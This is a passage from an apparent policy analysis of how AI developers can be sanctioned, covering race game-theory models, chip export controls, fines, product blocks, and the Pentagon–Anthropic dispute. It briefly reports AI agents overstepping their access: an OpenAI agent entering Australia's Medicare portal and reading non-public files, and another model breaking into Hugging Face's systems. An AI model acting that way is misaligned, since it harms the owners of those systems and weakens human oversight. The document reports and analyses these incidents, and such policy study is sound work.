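|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | No punishment | Unsafe developer, after 67 rounds | 0.78 (safe developers) |
| 1 | 1 | Unsafe developer, after 198 rounds | About 0.6 |
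| 1.5 | 1.5 | Nobody | About 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 1 | Punisher, after 142 rounds | 0 |

In the third row, the punisher brings both companies to a standstill, which removes almost the whole dilemma zone. This is surprising for a sanction with a fine-to-cost ratio of only 1. It works because the winner takes nearly everything, so a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little more to lose by punishing. The safe developer gives up 0.6 per round and spends 1 on precautions that earn it nothing, while the rival loses an average of 152 if no disaster strikes.

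The sanction in the fourth row causes the most trouble, even though it slows the punisher only a little and its target a lot. The punisher moves at 0.7 and its target at 0.5, so the punisher wins the whole prize, which averages about 70 per round, compared with 50 when it shares the prize with a safe rival. It profits from having an offender to punish, much as agents with the time-out beam profited from removing a competitor. Punishers therefore take over even when the risk of disaster is zero, and everyone develops slowly although speed would have earned them more. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

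How seriously to take over-regulation depends on whose payoffs the model counts. "Best for all" means best for the developers on average, and nobody outside the race has a payoff. The 2019 paper also considers disasters that destroy a safe rival's earnings and finds the same thresholds in the short race, but a safe developer that is losing earns only 0.6 per round. If a disaster would also hurt the public, speed might be worth having only at risks far below 0.33.

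The model also averages payoffs over the length of the race. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but get it in two-thirds of the time, so averaging makes the prize worth 50% more to them. This makes sense if they can move straight on to another race. If there is only one race and payoffs are added up instead, two safe developers get 5,100 each and two unsafe ones get about 5,133 each before the risk, so speed is worth it only when the risk is below 1%. Most of the innovation zone then disappears, along with most of the harm from punishing too much.

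Rewards do not lead to over-regulation in this model. A rewarding developer plays safe and slows itself down to speed up a safe rival. Safe developers that accept this help but give none always beat the rewarders, because the extra speed wins them the prize, so rewarders stay rare. Rewarders still promote safety because they can displace unsafe developers and then be replaced by ordinary safe ones. In the dilemma zone, rewards work better than punishment only when the rewarder gives up a lot of speed and the recipient gains a lot. At a risk of 0.75, for example, they work better when the rewarder gives up 1.5 of speed and the recipient gains 3.

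Two rewarders then move at 2.5, well above the unsafe speed of 1.5, and are still assumed to face no risk. That assumption is hard to accept if the danger comes from capabilities advancing faster than safety research, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a faster "safe" developer could itself cross the threshold. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is and sanctions when the risk is known to be high, and their advice on sanctions seems sounder than their advice on rewards.

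### Punishing only broken pledges

A regulator that knew the risk could simply refrain from punishing in the innovation zone, but early in a technology's life it usually doesn't know. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting developers sort themselves. Before the race, each says whether it will commit to safety, and the pledge takes effect only if both commit. A developer that breaks the pledge can be slowed down, while one that never made it goes free. There are five types:

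- Punishers commit, play safe if the rival also commits, and punish a rival that cheats.
- Other signatories behave the same way but never punish, which makes them second-order free riders.
- Cheats commit and play unsafe anyway.
- Open risk-takers refuse to commit and play unsafe.
- Independent safe developers refuse to commit but play safe regardless.

When the risk is 0.2, two open risk-takers earn 61.6 each, more than the 51 that two safe signatories earn, and nobody is allowed to punish the risk-takers. Open risk-takers become the most common type, so over-regulation doesn't arise.

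At a risk of 0.6, developers no longer gain by refusing to sign, mainly because punishers and other signatories play safe only with a rival that has committed. An open risk-taker therefore earns 30.8 against a signatory, compared with the 61 it could have earned by exploiting a safe opponent. Two signatories still earn 51 each, minus whatever they give up to commit. Punishment, which slows its target, is needed only against cheats, who sign to get a safe opponent. Some cheats survive when punishing slows the punisher as much as the target.

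Han and colleagues get similar results when an outside institution imposes the slowdown. If the institution punishes every unsafe developer, it over-regulates just as peers do, and punishing only developers who break a pledge solves the problem. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the three arrangements, and only the one with pledges reduces unsafe play in the dilemma zone while leaving the innovation zone unchanged.

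The model's main weakness when applied to AI developers is that every race is between two players. A signatory can be careful in its race with another signatory and careless in its race with a company that refused to sign. A real developer trains one leading AI model at a time and can't do both. If five companies sign and a sixth stays out, the five have to choose between letting the sixth exploit them and abandoning safety among themselves, and the two-player model doesn't predict which they would choose. The exemption for honest risk-takers also looks less attractive when outsiders can be hurt, since a company that openly refuses to take precautions may be just as dangerous as one that secretly skips them.

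### Copying, honesty and retaliation

The compliance zone depends on assuming a large population in which developers copy successful ones. If there are only two companies and each chooses its best reply to the other, both can remain unsafe at a risk level where the population model predicts safety. Even at a disaster risk of 0.9, a company with an unsafe rival earns 7.7 by being unsafe too and 0.6 by being safe. Safe developers in a large population can meet one another, prosper and be copied, but two rivals have no other companies to meet or copy.

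How often developers play unsafe also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers on networks. When each competed with its four neighbours on a grid, the results hardly changed. When a few developers had very many connections and most had few, unsafe play fell across nearly all combinations of risk and speed. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on a well-connected minority. But the leading AI companies don't form such a network, since nearly all of them compete with one another.

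People don't behave much like the imitators in the model either. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play the race in pairs with the same round payoffs and a prize of 100. A player who always chose unsafe development and won faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything. Unsafe play was no less frequent at 90% than at 60%. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. If the two players were level and the player's own last move had been safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 80%. The evolutionary model fitted the data best when success had very little influence on which strategy spread.

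Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, so a sanction that slows its target might encourage unsafe play. But this link was clearest when both players had just been safe, and it did not hold for players who had just been unsafe, who are the ones a punisher would slow. These analyses were exploratory, and the experiment included no sanctions, so how people would respond to being slowed is still unknown.

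Language models are no better a match. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the race with seven models in groups of two to five and found neither a common strategy nor a steady rise in unsafe play as the number of competitors grew. Some models could recite the rules but made mistakes in tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about strategy.

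Honest detection is a more serious assumption. Punishers in these models never accuse a safe rival, because their strategy doesn't allow it. With the sanction in the fourth row of the punishment table, a developer that falsely accused a safe rival would cut the rival's speed from 1 to 0 and raise its own average winnings from the prize from 50 to about 70 per round. Han and colleagues acknowledge that companies could have bad motives for slowing each other down, and mention cyber-attacks, but they model only safe developers punishing unsafe ones.

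The targets in these models also never retaliate. Suppose an unsafe developer can reply with the same sanction, at the same small loss of its own speed. The punisher then stops completely, while the unsafe developer continues at a speed of 0.2 and wins after almost 500 rounds. By the model's formulas, punishers then prevail only when the risk exceeds about 0.5. This threshold is still lower than the 0.78 without punishment, because the retaliating developer has to wait so long for its prize. Retaliation in this case weakens the sanction without cancelling it, but the company that tried to enforce the rule loses the race.

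### When the sanction is the race itself

Two models from autumn 2026 have two players who think ahead instead of a population of imitators. Neither model includes a separate way to punish, so a player can only threaten to stop holding back.

Fudenberg and Koh show when that threat is enough. Two firms advance in step with the safety threshold, and if either pulls ahead, both race forever. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. In one of their numerical examples, the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. If the chance of disaster above the threshold is constant, three cases follow:

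- Below a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, the firms can't sustain permanent restraint, because each would rather race even if that makes the other race too.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both restraint and racing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by pausing even if its rival never does.

The threat is credible in the middle case because a firm whose rival is racing does best by racing too. The firm doesn't have to be willing to punish at a loss, and with only two firms, it can't leave the punishment to someone else. The threat works here and fails in the race of Han and colleagues because here the firms' profits accumulate over time and a small head start doesn't decide the outcome. The most important disagreement between these models is probably about which kind of race AI development resembles.

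The threat is weaker when a rival sees new capabilities only after a delay. With the same payoffs, restraint survives a delay of up to 0.61 time units when the disaster rate is 0.9, but only 0.09, about 85% less, when the rate is 0.6. Companies that think the risk is moderate would therefore need much faster detection to trust each other than companies that think it is high.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats detection as uncertain and expensive. Two countries pause AI development, and either can secretly resume. In the illustrative payoffs, each gets 2.5 if both comply, while a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Its threat to restart is credible because it would get only 0.6 if it kept pausing. A country no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of timely detection reaches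 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

The level of monitoring needed to deter cheating is encouragingly low, but at exactly that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

The pause also becomes harder to police as it goes on. Because computing power keeps growing, the time a cheating country needs to reach the leader's frozen position falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more, and each country will pay only as much as it gains from the agreement. In the example, the cost reaches that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

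Gan assumes that every finding is true. With these payoffs, a false alarm that restarted the race would lower each country's payoff by 1.5, the whole gain from cooperating. The only sanction in either model is to resume racing, so punishing a defecting developer brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

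## What states can do to AI developers, and what they have done

A government can penalise a developer without restarting a race. It can withhold chips from the developer, fine it, block its product or stop buying from it. Governments have tried or prepared each of these measures, though seldom because a developer had broken a safety rule.

### Withholding chips

Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce almost all of the fast memory the chips need. A developer cut off from these companies has to use weaker chips or fewer of them.

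The US government can use these choke points even with foreign suppliers, because it requires licences for many goods made abroad with American technology. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. It also keeps an Entity List of organisations that can't be sold controlled goods without a licence, and it usually refuses to grant one. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, one of China's leading model developers, because it said Zhipu's work helped the Chinese military. Zhipu kept releasing models and floated its shares in Hong Kong a year later.

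The rules for the country as a whole changed repeatedly:

- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it in May, two days before companies had to comply.
- In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from these sales.
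- In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026.

With the last two changes, the government stood to earn money by not applying the sanction. A punisher who can profit this way has a reason to relent even if the target hasn't changed its behavior.

Enforcement has had gaps too. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, which he had long denied. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that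 Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres, but kept selling to the company until June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024. A Chinese developer can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, without bringing any into China. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

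The senators also doubt the government's own enforcers. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, whose department issues the licences, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. This is consistent with the controls slowing Chinese developers down, but it doesn't show how large the gap would have been without them. Even if the controls caused all of it, they have delayed Chinese models by only months.

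A more basic problem with the controls as a sanction for unsafe conduct is that they apply to a Chinese developer because it is Chinese. One that tests its models thoroughly loses the same access to chips as one that doesn't test them at all, and neither can regain it by being careful. An American developer that breaks a safety rule keeps its access. A government could make licences depend on safety audits, but none of the changes above did so.

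### Fining a developer

States can fine a developer for what it did. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. The Commission can also test a model, order the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

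A fine by December 2026 would have been unusually quick. Under the Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. The Commission can also begin by requesting documents, and it doesn't have to announce those requests.

California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

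These amounts are very small next to what a developer might gain by breaking the rules. Suppose a company makes $50 million by skipping tests it had promised and releasing a model early. If the authorities detect half of such breaches, the fine has to exceed $100 million to deter it. At that detection rate, a $1 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $500,000. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would exceed $100 million for any company with a turnover above about $3.3 billion.

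California's law is otherwise close to the arrangement that Han and colleagues favoured in their race model, where only developers that break a pledge face punishment. But every pledge in the model is a pledge to be safe, whereas developers in California write much of their own frameworks and can reduce their risk of punishment by promising less.

### Blocking a chatbot

A state can block a product without proving what the developer did internally or having a way to collect money from abroad. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that European law didn't apply to it. South Korea had DeepSeek's app removed from app stores that February and let it return in late April, after the company changed its privacy practices. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of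 Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The company restricted the feature, and both countries restored access within about three weeks.

The blocks of Grok are a fairly good example of a sanction that worked, since the offence stopped and the penalty then ended. But anyone with the app could see that offence, whereas a government can't easily find out whether a developer skipped a test before training its next model.

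A country with a small market also can't impose a large loss on a global company by acting alone. If the country accounts for 1% of a developer's revenue, a month's block costs the developer less than a thousandth of its annual revenue. Several countries acting together can impose a larger loss, as several punishers do in a public-goods game, but each gives up a product its own citizens and companies use.

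### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI got into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the company revealed the breach in September.

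White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament in early October and described new safeguards against rogue agents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but it didn't publish the review's findings. Under two of the proposals described in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government would consider making AI companies report misbehaving models and cyber incidents within a set time, and would draw up options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

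A failure-to-prevent offence would address a gap that AI agents create in hacking laws, which generally punish people who meant to break in. In this case, it seems that nobody meant to. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar law for AI would let a prosecutor ask what precautions the developer took, without proving that anyone intended the breach or deciding whether a model can intend anything.

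Mandatory reporting matters because Australia found out about the incident from OpenAI. If a country can penalise only the breaches that companies disclose, companies have a reason to keep quiet. The penalty for concealing an incident therefore has to be much heavier than the penalty for the incident itself, and the government needs some chance of discovering hidden incidents.

Nearly everything Australia announced in November was preparation for the next case. The Straits Times expects new AI laws from 2027. It also reports that the breach has increased scrutiny of approvals for data centres, which may give Australia more influence over developers than the new laws. None of the leading developers are based in Australia, but they want its land and electricity, and it can refuse a planning application without proving an offence in court.

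### Refusing to buy: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also buy AI, and they can switch to another supplier. In early 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) went well beyond that in a dispute with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

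On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the government took three steps:

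- President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it.
- Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the business had nothing to do with the military.
- In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut Claude out of military systems and defence contracts. No American company had received such a designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

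The government argues that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves the right to refuse. The Pentagon warned in a memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. It also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. The Pentagon says that Anthropic offered exceptions to its limits during negotiations, but only if officials called to request them in real time. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. He grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business (Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

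Anthropic replied that it can't access, alter or shut down a model the military has deployed, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and existing law didn't account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It had also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In its view, the government was punishing it for taking the disagreement public.

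Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) covers the second ruling in detail.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law that dates from 2010 | A supply-chain security law of 2018 |
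| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The exclusion followed from refusing a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | Having one afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation and both wider bans struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

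The courts reached different results largely because they applied different definitions. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. Applying the broader one, it accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic has no kill switch for the current version of Claude, but the majority didn't find this decisive, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the military will need new versions.

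Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion, and didn't think the law covered a contractor openly enforcing limits that the government dislikes. The courts also disagreed about the facts. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The California judge, Rita Lin, gave weight to this email, which she found hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a saboteur.

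On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Until a court rules otherwise, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the California ruling blocks the ban across other agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business.

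### Enforcing a rule or punishing restraint

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic can be seen as enforcing a rule or as punishing restraint, depending on whether restraint includes limits on a customer. In Harvest, a cooperator limits what it takes for itself, whereas Anthropic was limiting what its customer could do. Hegseth had announced in January that every Pentagon contract for AI had to permit any lawful use, and he told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. If this was rule enforcement, the military had a published condition for all its AI suppliers and excluded the one that rejected it. Defenders of the Pentagon can add that elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they use weapons.

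There is also a case for calling it punishment of restraint. Anthropic gave up business to keep two limits, and it based at least one of them on a judgement that its technology wasn't safe enough for the task. The limits had been in its terms for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a security clearance and a large contract. A supplier that rejects a new condition normally loses only the contract. This contract was worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times as much. The California court noted that the government hadn't rebutted this estimate. The court's injunction in March prevented much of the loss.

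The scope of each measure helps distinguish the two views. Both sides in court, and Judge Lin, accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor. Ending the contract would have been enough to enforce the Pentagon's condition, and the designation under the 2018 law extended the same exclusion to the work of Pentagon contractors. The order that defence contractors drop Anthropic even for civilian business went much further than the condition required, so it is the hardest measure to explain as enforcement. The appeals court's ruling doesn't depend on that order.

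The designation doesn't quite fit the definition of antisocial punishment, because developers had no shared safety rule that Anthropic was keeping and its rivals had broken. It could still affect other developers in a similar way. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the designation. A company deciding whether to restrict dangerous uses of its models now has to consider that risk, even if it thinks the Pentagon was right.

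The government also had a lot to lose. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon needed up to six months to replace it. By April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model for cyber defence. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that after the March injunction the administration removed the labels and let agencies and contractors continue to use Claude. States may struggle to maintain a sanction against a developer whose products they need.

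### Which developers each lever reaches

The levers differ in which developers they can reach. The table assumes that the United States controls the chips and that any country can use the other three levers.

| Lever | Domestic developer | Foreign developer | Open-weight model already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | No | Yes, if it can't smuggle, rent or replace the chips | Only by making it harder to run the model on a large scale |
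| Fines | Yes | Yes, if it has customers or assets in the country | The publisher, perhaps, but not the copies |
| Blocking the product | Yes | Yes, within the country | Apps and websites that offer it, but not downloaded copies |
| Refusing to buy | Yes, if it sells to the government or its contractors | Only if it does the same | Official use of it |

The United States has strong formal powers over domestic AI developers, but the strongest action it has taken against one was in a dispute over military terms. It could in principle take the same action against a company that skipped its safety tests. Against a foreign developer, most countries can act only on what the company earns or owns within their borders, which for some developers is very little.

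Governments can't recall an open-weight model once its developer has published the trained network for anyone to download. When Italy acted against DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, the company had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell it. An Italian company could therefore keep running R1 on its own computers without sending any data to China. To stop such a model from spreading, a government has to know what the developer is about to publish and act before release. A foreign developer that gives its models away and sells nothing abroad has little to fear from fines, blocks or lost contracts. It still needs chips, but as long as the controls on them depend only on its nationality, it can't improve its access by being more careful about what it releases.

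## What rival developers, suppliers and staff can do

Companies would mostly punish an offender by refusing to deal with it. A rival can cut off the offender's access to its own models, a supplier can stop selling it computing power, and researchers can refuse to work for it. Companies in the AI industry have taken steps like these, but hardly ever because a developer had broken a safety rule.

### Cutting off a rival

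AI companies use one another's models, so each can withhold access from the others. On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers were using Anthropic's coding tool to test GPT-5 (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models at coding, writing and safety. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms, and OpenAI called it "industry standard".

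Anthropic was enforcing a commercial rule when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, because its terms bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. It said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The cut-off doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much, since OpenAI released GPT-5 six days later.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, a coding software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf had broken no rule, but Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had more to lose than OpenAI did, because many of its customers wanted Claude and it had less than a week to find another source.

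Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers in September 2025 is harder to classify because it had both security and competitive motives. It covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever the customer operates (Free Malaysia Today, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025). Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also feared these customers would use Claude to speed up their own AI development. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

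One way to tell safety enforcement from rivalry or geopolitics is to ask whether a careful company in the target's position would have kept its access. A careful company would still have lost access under the ban on Chinese-owned customers, the US chip controls and the withdrawal from Windsurf, so none of these gave the target a reason to be more careful.

Anthropic's ban shows that a developer will give up revenue to exclude someone. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps 2 to 6% of its annual revenue, which was then running at about $5 billion. The targets could still use models made by Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, and some users in China reach Claude through VPNs (services that hide a user's location), as RTÉ notes.

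### Joining forces against copying

Developers have cooperated more closely against distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused several Chinese startups of doing this covertly, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. In February 2026 Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

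Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that by April the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The forum is an industry body whose other members are Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

Sharing information about copiers makes detection more likely. If each of three developers independently spots half of all copiers, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will spot a given copier and can warn the others. Developers also have a strong selfish reason to take part. US authorities estimate that copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Anthropic also argues that copied models may lack the original's safeguards, but the companies would want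 to stop copying even if this were false.

If a member of the Forum committed a safety breach, the evidence would usually be inside its own offices, and a rival that reported the breach would recover no lost sales. The Forum could perhaps expel the member, but the expelled company would then stop hearing about threats to its models, and the other members would stop hearing what it had learned.

### Relaxing one's own safeguards

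The developers' published safety frameworks cover careless rivals in more detail, but they describe changes in the developer's own conduct. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when it appeared.

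Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that no longer committed it to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. Kaplan argued that such a promise made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 says that whether it adopts the listed protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

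A developer that relaxes its safeguards can hurt an unsafe rival, as a punishment would, but it does so out of self-interest. In the race model of Han and colleagues, at a disaster risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer's earnings fall from 61 to 30.8 per round when the other developer becomes unsafe too. The other developer's earnings rise from 0.6 to 30.8, so it would make the same change even if the first had done nothing wrong. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster also rises from 60% to 84%. Unlike a fine, this extra risk falls on everyone, including developers that kept the rule.

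A developer that knew its rival would reply at once might still be deterred, because it would earn 30.8, less than the 51 each earns when both are safe. OpenAI's conditions weaken that threat by making its reply slow and small. This is better for safety once a rival has defected, but it gives the rival less reason not to defect. A promise to stay more protective than the offender does little for safety if the offender has almost no safeguards.

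In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the document, after finding that its Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities and after another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The new version may drop the matching clause.

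Companies can also copy each other's better practices, as OpenAI did when it promised to follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators. Amodei describes one mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then "become much more interested" in it. He adds that this works best for the leading company, although staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. This is Amodei's account of his own company, and it offers little evidence about a developer that is content with the recruits it gets.

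### What competition law allows

Anthropic did not need permission to cut off OpenAI, because American law generally lets a company choose its customers. Joint action is much riskier. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn some group boycotts, in which rivals agree to stop dealing with someone, without weighing any justification. Since a 1985 Supreme Court case about an office-supplies cooperative, they have mostly done so when the boycotters have market power or control something the target needs to compete. Otherwise, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

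Two older cases resemble a safety boycott. In the 1930s American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. Their guild inspected shops, held hearings and fined members who broke the agreement, so it also punished members for failing to punish the shops. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, partly because it had set itself up as a private government. In 1961 the Court allowed a suit by a maker of gas burners to go ahead. The company said that an association influenced by its competitors had unfairly denied its burner a safety seal, and that gas utilities refused to supply homes that used unapproved burners. A group of AI developers might want much the same sanction, with suppliers withholding computing power instead of gas.

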